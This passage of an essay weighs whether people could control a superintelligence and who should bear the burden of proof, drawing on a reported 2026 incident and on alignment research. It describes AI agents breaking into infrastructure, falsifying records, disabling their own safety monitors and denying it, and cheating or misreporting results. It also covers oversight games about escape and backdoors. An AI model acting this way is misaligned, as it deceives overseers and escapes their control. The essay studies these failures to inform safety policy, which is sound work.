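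A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are so many agents. If 10 per cent of 1,200 agents would have broken into infrastructure, about one still would after the reduction. In July, a single agent was enough to start the message board that the others used.

The agents' attempts to falsify records could matter more in the long run, because people need accurate records to supervise an AI. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. They were all small in scale, and Greenblatt describes them as easy to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be right if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI didn't observe the same attempts.

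Some of the evidence is less alarming. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others expressed doubts but carried on. One noted that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

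The incident supports one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Someone who thinks that training produces agents that pursue success regardless of what people want would have expected something like it. But several optimists can explain it too. LeCun had called language models intrinsically unsafe in 2023. Belrose and Pope could answer that training had worked just as they described, because OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded agents for cheating.

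If the incident was 90 per cent likely on the pessimists' view and 60 per cent likely on the optimists', someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the pessimists a 60 per cent chance of being right. The incident is harder to reconcile with the view that existing language models will stay within their limits without much supervision.

The incident doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to control. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in the wind in 1940 because its design was bad, and engineers opened a sturdier bridge there in 1950. Likewise, the agents got past one particular set of safeguards, and people then shut them down. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the main model's family by 23 July, though it found another copy in use six days later.

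### Did people correct the early failures?

The incident is better evidence about the practical claim, which depends on what companies do as well as on what is technically possible. OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the software test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.
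- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board the next day.
- On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the two the following day.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some should have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

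An optimist would conclude that there was plenty of warning and that better procedures would have stopped the agents in time. A pessimist can accept this and reply that one of the world's leading AI companies didn't have those procedures. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so the warnings were probably much easier to see than those a superintelligence would give.

After the incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for more of its work with its most capable models. In October it disclosed that agents had weakened such monitoring twice. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), staff had told one agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and the agent switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told a programmer that it hadn't.

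OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. An agent told to send no messages might switch off alerts simply because they are messages. The second agent's denial is more worrying, but the agent may have been mistaken about what it had done. Both sides could have expected the first case, while the second would favour the pessimists if investigators found that the agent knew its denial was false.

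On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI reads. If so, a safety measure caused a new problem, as Yampolskiy would expect. But one case is weak evidence for his claim that every patch does this, and OpenAI is uncertain about the cause.

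Tests can also stop a release. Suppose a company shelved a new model because it kept exceeding its permissions in internal tests. An optimist could say that testing had worked, because the company found the problem before the public had the model, while a pessimist could say that the problem had persisted even after the July incident made it famous. Neither would have reason to be surprised, so the decision would be weak evidence for either view.

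Calculating a failure rate from the known incidents requires knowing how many times agents behaved well. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Scoop* that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 1,000 over 30 million runs, but one in 100,000 over three billion runs.

### Can AI systems repair other AI systems?

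Many optimists expect AI to help with alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests without showing the agents the questions. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

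*f* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the score before training and *s* the score after. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve every test. A method that closed 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 4 per cent on another would score √(0.64 × 0.04) = 16 per cent, although the ordinary average is 34 per cent.

The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. For each failure, their highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test they had not been told about, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in comparisons on the model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the full team of agents closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

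Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not improve it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

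Another experiment is closer to the problem of superintelligence, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 points on a common index. Sonnet was also trying to raise the score on this kind of audit, so the 65 per cent may exaggerate how well the trained model would behave elsewhere.

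Chen and colleagues caught their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

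Belrose and Pope would have predicted this success, since they think ordinary training is good at changing an AI's behaviour. Yudkowsky could reply that researchers already had tests for all ten failures, and that he is worried about failures nobody can safely test for. He never claimed that people couldn't improve weak models, so the result was almost as likely on his view as on theirs. The result still slightly favours the optimists, because if the agents had failed even at this, it would have counted heavily against the optimists' view.

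### Can weaker systems oversee stronger ones?

An AI that repairs another must also be able to notice when the other is deceiving it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from deceiving or outwitting it. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games.

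They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. If there were three steps and each had an 80 per cent chance, the whole chain would have a 51 per cent chance. For a total gap of 400 points, they calculated these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
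|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The chances were even lower against stronger opponents. A pessimist would say that even the best of these figures is hopelessly low if people have only one chance. An optimist would answer that people can use more than one overseer and can choose the rules, as they did when they made debate easier for the judge than the other games. Engels and colleagues also point out that a game about escape is very different from a real escape.

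The percentages are projections from the models' results in single games, since nobody ran the full chains. They are a good reason not to rely only on one chain of overseers. But both sides expected weaker models to lose often to stronger ones, so the study doesn't support either side's view on whether people can keep control by other means.

### Does success with weaker systems carry over?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that even a long record of success with weaker systems would not be enough. At some point, they say, an AI will become powerful enough to win a conflict with humanity. People can learn only from tests that happen before that point, while they can still survive a failure and correct it, but a method of control has to work afterwards, when they can't.

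They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it is on its way. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, but astronauts could visit it and correct the problem. Nobody could do the same for the Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999 because two teams used different units of measurement.

The change also affects what people can learn from an AI's good behaviour. An AI that wants people to stay in charge will cooperate, but so will one that wants to take over and knows it would lose. The two behave differently only when the second expects to win, so if it is patient enough, no amount of good behaviour before then will help people tell them apart.

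Unlike this patient AI, the agents of July 2026 misbehaved in ways that people could discover, wrote down their reasons and gained nothing by misbehaving. This suggests that failures will be visible for a while, which helps developers correct them. But if developers keep removing the failures they can see, a growing share of the remaining failures will be hard to detect.

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI does not become superintelligent in one leap. LeCun, for example, expects engineers to make AI smarter step by step and correct problems as they go. On this view, the last system that couldn't defeat humanity would be only slightly weaker than the first that could, so experience with the weaker system would be a good guide to the stronger one. An AI that could defeat people on their own might also still lose to people who had the help of thousands of slightly weaker AIs.

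*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this plan. People first confirm that one agent isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. They then use it to gather evidence about its slightly more capable successor, use the successor to study the next one, and so on. As long as each step is small, every agent should be able to do the research the next step requires.

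Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, but gave up the idea when experiments and a better theory counted against it. But if researchers mistakenly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after deploying it.

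They also think mistakes made by AI agents doing research would be harder for people to spot than those of human researchers. Training rewards an agent for work that its human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones those judges overlook. Agents trained the same way may also make the same mistakes, so ten favourable reports from them might be little better than one. Agents already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent.

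Chen and colleagues' results don't refute this argument. Their agents worked on failures that a computer could score, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions that no test answers, such as what those scores imply about a much more capable system.

Small steps help only if people correct mistakes between them. Suppose there are 20 generations between today's AI and the first that could defeat humanity, and each has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous flaw. If nobody corrects these flaws, the chance of reaching that AI without one is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If people find and remove nine out of ten flaws before the next generation, the chance is 0.995^20, or about 90 per cent.

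The events at OpenAI are discouraging in this respect, because staff restarted the tests two days after finding a serious breach, before they understood it. But the company later paused some of its training and added safeguards, which it would have had no chance to do after a takeover. The events also offer evidence about whether earlier systems would help people against later ones. Agents based on two different models took part in the July attack, so an AI won't necessarily side with people against another AI. But some agents refused to take part, and others took steps to prevent the transfer of private data.

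Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there must be a first system with a real chance of winning, if such systems are ever built. But some of what people learned from its predecessors could still be useful. A person walking out on a frozen lake learns something about the ice ahead from the ice underfoot, even though it will break at some point. How much this helps depends on how quickly the ice gets thinner, whether it creaks before it breaks, and whether the person turns back when it creaks.

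### Observations that would favour one side

Some results would be much likelier on one view than on the other. These would favour the optimists:

- Developers settle on a safeguard in advance, and outside testers find that it still works, without adjustment, on several more capable generations.
- The failure rate falls as models become more capable, even on equally difficult tasks. It might drop, for example, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and then one in 100,000.
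- Agents that have a real opportunity to exceed their permissions, and no sign that anyone is watching, report it instead.

These would favour the pessimists:

- Models behave well in tests and worse when they have good reason to believe that nobody is monitoring them.
- Developers train a failure away, and it returns in a form that their monitors miss.
- More capable models hide their intentions from people more often, and not just from automatic scorers.

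Knowing why a model misbehaved would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also train a model without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The July incident would look like an ordinary engineering mistake if removing a few badly designed tasks stopped the behaviour. But if agents behaved the same way after very different kinds of training, that would be a bad sign for future systems.

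A fall in the number of incidents would be harder to interpret. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. If so, a fall could mean that agents were behaving better or that they were better at avoiding notice. Developers could investigate by planting failures and counting how many their monitors catch. If the monitors caught 98 out of 100, the fall would be more reassuring, but only about failures no harder to detect than the planted ones.

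## Who should bear the burden if neither side can prove its case?

Nobody has proven that people could or couldn't control a superintelligence, and tests of weaker systems don't settle the question. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to build one, and they can do so by comparing what people could gain with what they could lose. This comparison is also relevant to who should bear the burden of proof.

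### How small would the risk have to be?

Let B be the gain from a superintelligence that people keep under control, L the loss if they fail to control it, and *p* the chance that they fail. Never building it counts as zero. On average, building brings

(1 − *p*)B − *p*L,

which is above zero only if

*p* < B / (B + L).

If losing control would be 999 times as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk of losing control is one in a thousand. At a risk of 1 per cent, the average result would be a loss of nine times B, the benefit of success.

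The same reasoning can explain the standards of proof that courts use. If wrongly holding someone liable is as bad as wrongly letting them off, a court should hold them liable whenever the claim is more likely true than not, which is the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If L is 999 times B, a developer would have to show that the chance of keeping control is above 99.9 per cent.

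The value of L is in dispute. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die of something, and a superintelligence might prevent that. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and would live another 1,400 if all went well. She stands to lose 40 years and to gain 1,360, so building superintelligence raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting so high a risk, and his more complicated models allow for safety progress and for extra years being worth less and less. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

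His calculation covers only people who already exist. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Suppose, for example, that extinction would also prevent 1,000 future generations, each as large as today's population, and that if humanity survives, these people would live the same 80-year lives whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence now. The loss per person alive today is then 80,040 years instead of 40, and the limit falls from 97 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

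The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One problem with the surgery comparison is that a patient can consent to the risk of her own operation, whereas a company that built a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

The people deciding may also have unusual reasons to accept the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. Bengio adds that investors keep the profits while everyone shares the danger, as happened with fossil fuels. This is a reason not to let developers set the limit on acceptable risk themselves.

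### What waiting costs and what it buys

The formula compares building now with never building. People could also build later, at a lower risk *q*, after a delay that costs them D. Waiting is better than building now if

(*p* − *q*)(B + L) > D.

Even when the risk is low enough to justify building a superintelligence, it may be better to wait. Suppose L is again 999 times B and the risk is one in 2,000, which is below the limit. Building now is better than never building. But if a year of research would halve the risk, waiting for that year is better still, unless the losses from delay exceed a quarter of B.

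However, people could die because superintelligence was delayed. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, die each year. If a superintelligence would have saved all of them, and only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This overstates the number of deaths a delay would cause, because even a superintelligence would probably need years to cure every disease.

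Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as risks that a superintelligence could reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. The effect also depends on how much safer AI becomes during the delay. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, ten years of delay add about one percentage point of risk, which is offset only if people use the time to reduce the risk from AI by at least as much. McAleese notes that war could make AI more dangerous in the meantime, as could a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power that would let a new AI become very capable suddenly.

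The strongest reason to wait is that people can still build a superintelligence afterwards, whereas they can't undo a permanent loss of control. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people could control a certain design perfectly and a 10 per cent chance that they would certainly lose control of it. L is 999 times B, and ten years of research, costing 0.1B, would show which is true. The average results are:

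- Build now: 0.9B − 0.1 × 999B = −99B.
- Never build: 0.
- Do the research, then build only if the design is controllable: 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B.

Waiting is much better than building now. It is also better than a permanent ban, but only if the research is extremely reliable. If the research mistakenly approved one in 100 uncontrollable designs, the average result of waiting would fall from 0.8B to about −0.2B, and never building would be better.

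### The precautionary principle

Many people think that a serious possible harm is enough to put the burden of proof on whoever might cause it, which is one version of the precautionary principle. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?* sets out the version that the philosopher Rupert Read defends, in which those who advocate an action that could cause widespread harm must show that it won't.

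The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version of the precautionary principle. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI meets this condition because so many leading experts fear it could threaten humanity. It compares the experts' position to that of small island states in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, which said of conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

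That is a good reason for governments to act before anyone has proven the danger. But the Rio version only takes away an excuse for doing nothing, and doesn't require developers to prove that their systems are safe. Anyone arguing for that requirement needs a stronger version, like Read's.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objected that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a government forbids superintelligence because it might kill people, more people may die of diseases it would have cured. The government would then have to prove its ban was harmless, which it couldn't do either.

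Sunstein later defended a narrower principle, that people should take special precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he pointed out that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count, and that politicians may put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. This principle favours waiting if the worst result of building a superintelligence is extinction and the worst result of waiting is that cancer kills people for another 20 years. If waiting could also lead to extinction, for example through an engineered plague that only a superintelligence could stop, the principle favours neither choice, and people would have to ask whether building or waiting was more likely to cause extinction.

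### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who thinks people should use technology to overcome human limits, argued in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof belongs to "those who propose restrictive measures".

In More's view, supporters of precaution imagine the worst that a new technology could do and assume that restricting it does no harm. He wrote that if people had widely applied the precautionary principle in the past, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. He would allow a restriction only if the possible harm was severe and reasonably likely. Governments would also have to count the benefits people would lose, keep the restriction in proportion to the danger, and set a date for reconsidering it.

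These are sensible rules for restricting most technologies, but they don't show who should have the burden of proof. People value the freedom to innovate, but they also value being safe from dangers that others impose on them. For example, a chemist's freedom to experiment doesn't oblige his neighbours to prove that his laboratory will explode.

A more serious problem is that More relies on people learning from their mistakes. He wants those who cause harm to repair it or pay for it, as the common law requires. Learning from mistakes worked reasonably well for X-rays, where some early users suffered burns and cancers and later users learned to use shielding. But if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn or to receive compensation. More also wants people to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and loss of control might remain hypothetical until it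 was too late. A follower of More could make an exception for superintelligence, because he gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. But he also gives more certain threats priority over less certain ones, and these two rules conflict for extinction, which is irreversible but uncertain.

*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) suggests that how much knowledge people demand before acting is likely to depend on how the consequences would affect them. A company that profits from a new process will want to start using it and fix problems along the way, while people whose water it might contaminate will want to know more first. With superintelligence, a few companies would take much of the profit, but everyone would bear the risk.

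### Tegmark and Ball on a ban

In November 2025, the podcast Doom Debates released a debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball over the Statement on Superintelligence and its call for a ban. The host, Shapira, published a transcript titled *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Tegmark said America had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence. He wanted to treat AI like medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to satisfy independent experts before they can sell them. A company would have to show that its system wouldn't help terrorists make biological weapons, for example, and that people could keep it under control. The regulator would refuse approval until the company made a convincing case.

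Ball didn't deny that superintelligence was coming. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of it was very likely within 20 years. But he thought that every system of top-down regulation carries "a high burden of proof", and he doubted that the evidence about AI justified the cost. He had several objections:

- **The definition.** A law against superintelligence would have to define it, and would probably forbid harmless systems too. Ball expected that by about 2030 there would be an AI that had largely solved mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and he saw nothing inherently dangerous in that. Tegmark replied that the law should define the harms that people want to prevent and needn't mention superintelligence at all. Ball pointed out that this would be a licensing system rather than a ban.
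- **Proving a negative.** Regulators don't ask an aircraft maker to prove that its plane will never crash. They ask for positive evidence about its parts, such as the metal in the turbine blades. Ball didn't see what the equivalent would be for an AI that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that a regulator could simply ask how often the system would fail, and let the company work out how to show it.
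- **Misuse of the regulator.** Ball wouldn't be worried if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine judges to say no. He feared a panel of interest groups that would block useful models to protect jobs. Tegmark suggested starting with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government.
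- **Concentrated power.** Ball repeated his warning that a ban would create a dangerous power of its own, because the only group with permission to do the research would have a monopoly. His worst fear was a tyranny run by the few people who control AI, and he thought licensing could make it likelier.

Ball preferred to write standards after people had gained experience with a technology, and to deal with harms through lawsuits. Tegmark asked whom a company that was sued would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded that lawsuits are no help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for other kinds of policy. He favoured controls at particular points in the physical world, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. Such checks would make it harder for an AI to start a pandemic, but they wouldn't keep it under control if it had other ways to gain power.

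He also doubted that the leading companies would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that a company might not realise how dangerous its model was. A company could also lose control before release, as happened eight months later, when agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face.

I think Ball's objections about monopoly and interest groups are his best, because they would apply even if superintelligence were quite dangerous. A licensing system could itself do lasting damage, and its supporters should count that against it. But these are objections to a regulator with too much power, and they don't show that a company should be able to build a superintelligence without making a case to anyone.

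### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

The industries that Tegmark mentioned all put the burden on the company, but they set different standards and have different ways of meeting them.

Every drug has side effects, so a company that wants to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, that its drug is safe must in practice show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company tests the drug on animals, then on a few people, then on many more. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He greatly overstated the number of American victims, but the real history supports his argument better than his version does. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, withheld approval because the evidence of safety was inadequate. She didn't have to prove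 that the drug was dangerous, and the country avoided most of the harm it did elsewhere.

Putting the burden on the company also has drawbacks. Patients may die waiting for a good drug, and Ball argued that the FDA's methods have become outdated because they rely on average results from large groups of patients, while modern medicine increasingly needs treatments for one person's particular disease.

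Aircraft makers can't directly test whether they meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a plane has two independent hydraulic systems and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion.

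Tegmark said that before a company can start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The American regulator treats a figure of about that size as a goal, not a strict legal limit. At that rate per reactor, the world's 400 reactors would have a meltdown every 25 years on average. Large power stations have had five meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in very roughly 20,000 years of combined reactor operation, or about one in 4,000 years, which is worse than the target.

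| Technology | What the company has to show | Main evidence | If the evidence was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Benefits outweigh risks | Trials on people | Doctors notice and the regulator withdraws the drug |
| Aircraft | Catastrophic failure is extremely improbable | Tests of parts, flight tests and past accidents | Investigators find the fault and airlines ground the plane |
| Nuclear reactors | A meltdown is very unlikely and its effects are limited | Calculations from the failure rates of parts | People evacuate the area and engineers change other reactors |
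| Superintelligence | No agreed standard | Theory and tests of weaker systems | People may have no chance to correct the mistake |

All three industries rely on being able to correct mistakes. A drug trial with 3,000 volunteers will probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000, but doctors can discover it later. Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, and the test itself could cause a catastrophe. Engineers also have no failure rates for its parts, and they couldn't treat several safeguards as independent if one AI could attack them all.

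The figures therefore don't apply to AI either. A risk of one in 10,000 a year may be acceptable for a meltdown, which would make one region dangerous to live in. The same annual risk of extinction would add up to about 1 per cent over a century, ten times the limit that applies if L is 999 times B. But the rule that the company has to make its case first does apply to AI.

### Should people compare probabilities instead?

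Some people think the burden of proof is the wrong thing to argue about, because no experiment can show who ought to bear it, so the two sides could argue forever. In their view, each side should instead estimate how likely a catastrophe is and compare that with what is at stake.

When Shapira asked for numbers, Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if America continued to have nothing like an FDA for AI. Shapira concluded that their policies followed from their estimates, and that they would propose very similar policies if both put the chance at, say, 25 or 40 per cent.

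This explains much of the disagreement. If L is 999 times B, Ball's figure is a tenth of the limit and Tegmark's is 900 times the limit. But neither figure has much support. Tegmark cited a study he had written with three students, in which he said control failed 92 per cent of the time in the most optimistic scenario. This appears to be the study of chains of overseers by Engels, Baek and colleagues, but for a 400-point gap they projected failure only about 48 per cent of the time in the most favourable game. They also did not estimate the chance that humanity will lose control. Ball gave no calculation for his figure, which Shapira later misremembered as 0.1 per cent, ten times as high and exactly at the limit.

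Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such numbers therefore applies to both men. A similar difficulty arises over whether AI systems might be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that people can't confidently apply a precautionary principle if they can't tell whether the probability of consciousness is above the threshold for precautions.

But a rough estimate can be enough if it is far from the threshold. The surveys that Bengio, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss gave median estimates of 5 per cent, 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent for an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, all three are too high, and even the lowest is nearly four times the threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, all three are low enough. If it is 1 per cent, the estimates fall on both sides, and people can't decide by comparing probabilities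 alone.

When reasonable estimates disagree, people need a rule for deciding what to do, and a burden of proof is such a rule. It also gives someone a reason to improve the estimates. A company that bears the burden has to look for evidence and show it to others if it wants to build, but if the burden is on its critics, the company does better by not looking.

Leaving each company to make its own estimate also raises the chance that one of them builds a dangerous system. Suppose a superintelligence would be too dangerous to build, and each of five companies independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company decides for everyone. A shared regulator could also be wrong, but only one judgement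 would need to be correct, instead of all five.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to choose a rule while the evidence is still coming in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

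The report's findings on loss of control illustrate the difficulty. It drew on evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. But it found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A government that waits for a test to reveal the danger may therefore act too late.

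Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions one approach, "if-then" commitments, in which people decide in advance what they will do if a certain danger appears. For example, a company could promise that if one of its models can copy itself to outside computers without help, the company will stop training more capable models until it can prevent such copying. Such a promise lets people wait for evidence without arguing about what to do once it arrives. But it works only if tests detect the danger in time and the company keeps its word.

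Of the two mistakes in the dilemma, the one that leads to extinction is worse because it can't be undone. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though Ball is right that people who benefit from it will resist. So I think developers should bear the burden of proof for any system that might be able to defeat people's attempts to correct it. They choose whether to create the danger, have the best access to the evidence, and would receive much of the profit. For most other AI, More's rule is reasonable. Tegmark himself was happy to let people learn from their mistakes with self-driving cars and programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

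This leaves the question of who must show which kind of system a company is building. The two-part burden that courts use offers a fair answer. A regulator would first have to produce credible evidence that a proposed system could escape control, such as the system's results on tests of hacking or unaided research. The company would then have to persuade independent experts that the risk was below a published limit. For now, no company could do this for a superintelligence, so the rule would amount to a ban. Its supporters should accept More's demand for a fixed date to reconsider it, and should have to show then that researchers still had a realistic way to gather the missing evidence.

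## On whom do laws and company policies place the burden now?

None of the main laws and company policies in place in December 2026 makes a developer prove, in Yampolskiy's sense, that people could control a superintelligence before it builds one. Developers do have to produce some evidence about the risks of their systems, but they mostly set the standard for it themselves. The arrangements also differ in who examines the evidence and in what happens if it isn't good enough:

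| Arrangement | What the company has to show, and when | To whom | By what standard | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | That a major training run is safe enough, before starting or continuing it | Its own senior leaders | Their judgement | Any one of them can stop the run |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | What risks its models pose, in regular reports | The public and some outside reviewers | Its own judgement | No general duty to pause |
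| EU AI Act | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks, by the time of release and afterwards | The European Commission | Risks the company finds acceptable, subject to the Commission's review | Large fines, and possibly withdrawal of the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | That it follows its own safety framework, every year from 2028 | An independent auditor and state officials | The company's framework | Fines of up to $3 million per violation |
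| White House accord | That its safeguards work, during training and deployment | An outside auditor and a committee of its board | Standards the companies are to agree among themselves | No legal penalty |

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. A company that wants to train AI agents might argue as follows:

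- Claim: an agent in this training run is very unlikely to attack another organisation's computers.
- Argument: to do so, it would have to break out of its sandbox and avoid the monitor that watches for attacks.
- Evidence: in 10,000 trials, models that tried to break out of the sandbox never succeeded. The monitor caught 980 of 1,000 attacks that testers had planted.

By the rule of three, the sandbox probably fails in at most 0.03 per cent of attempts, and the monitor missed 2 per cent of the planted attacks. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is about 0.0003 × 0.02 = 0.000006, or six in a million attempts.

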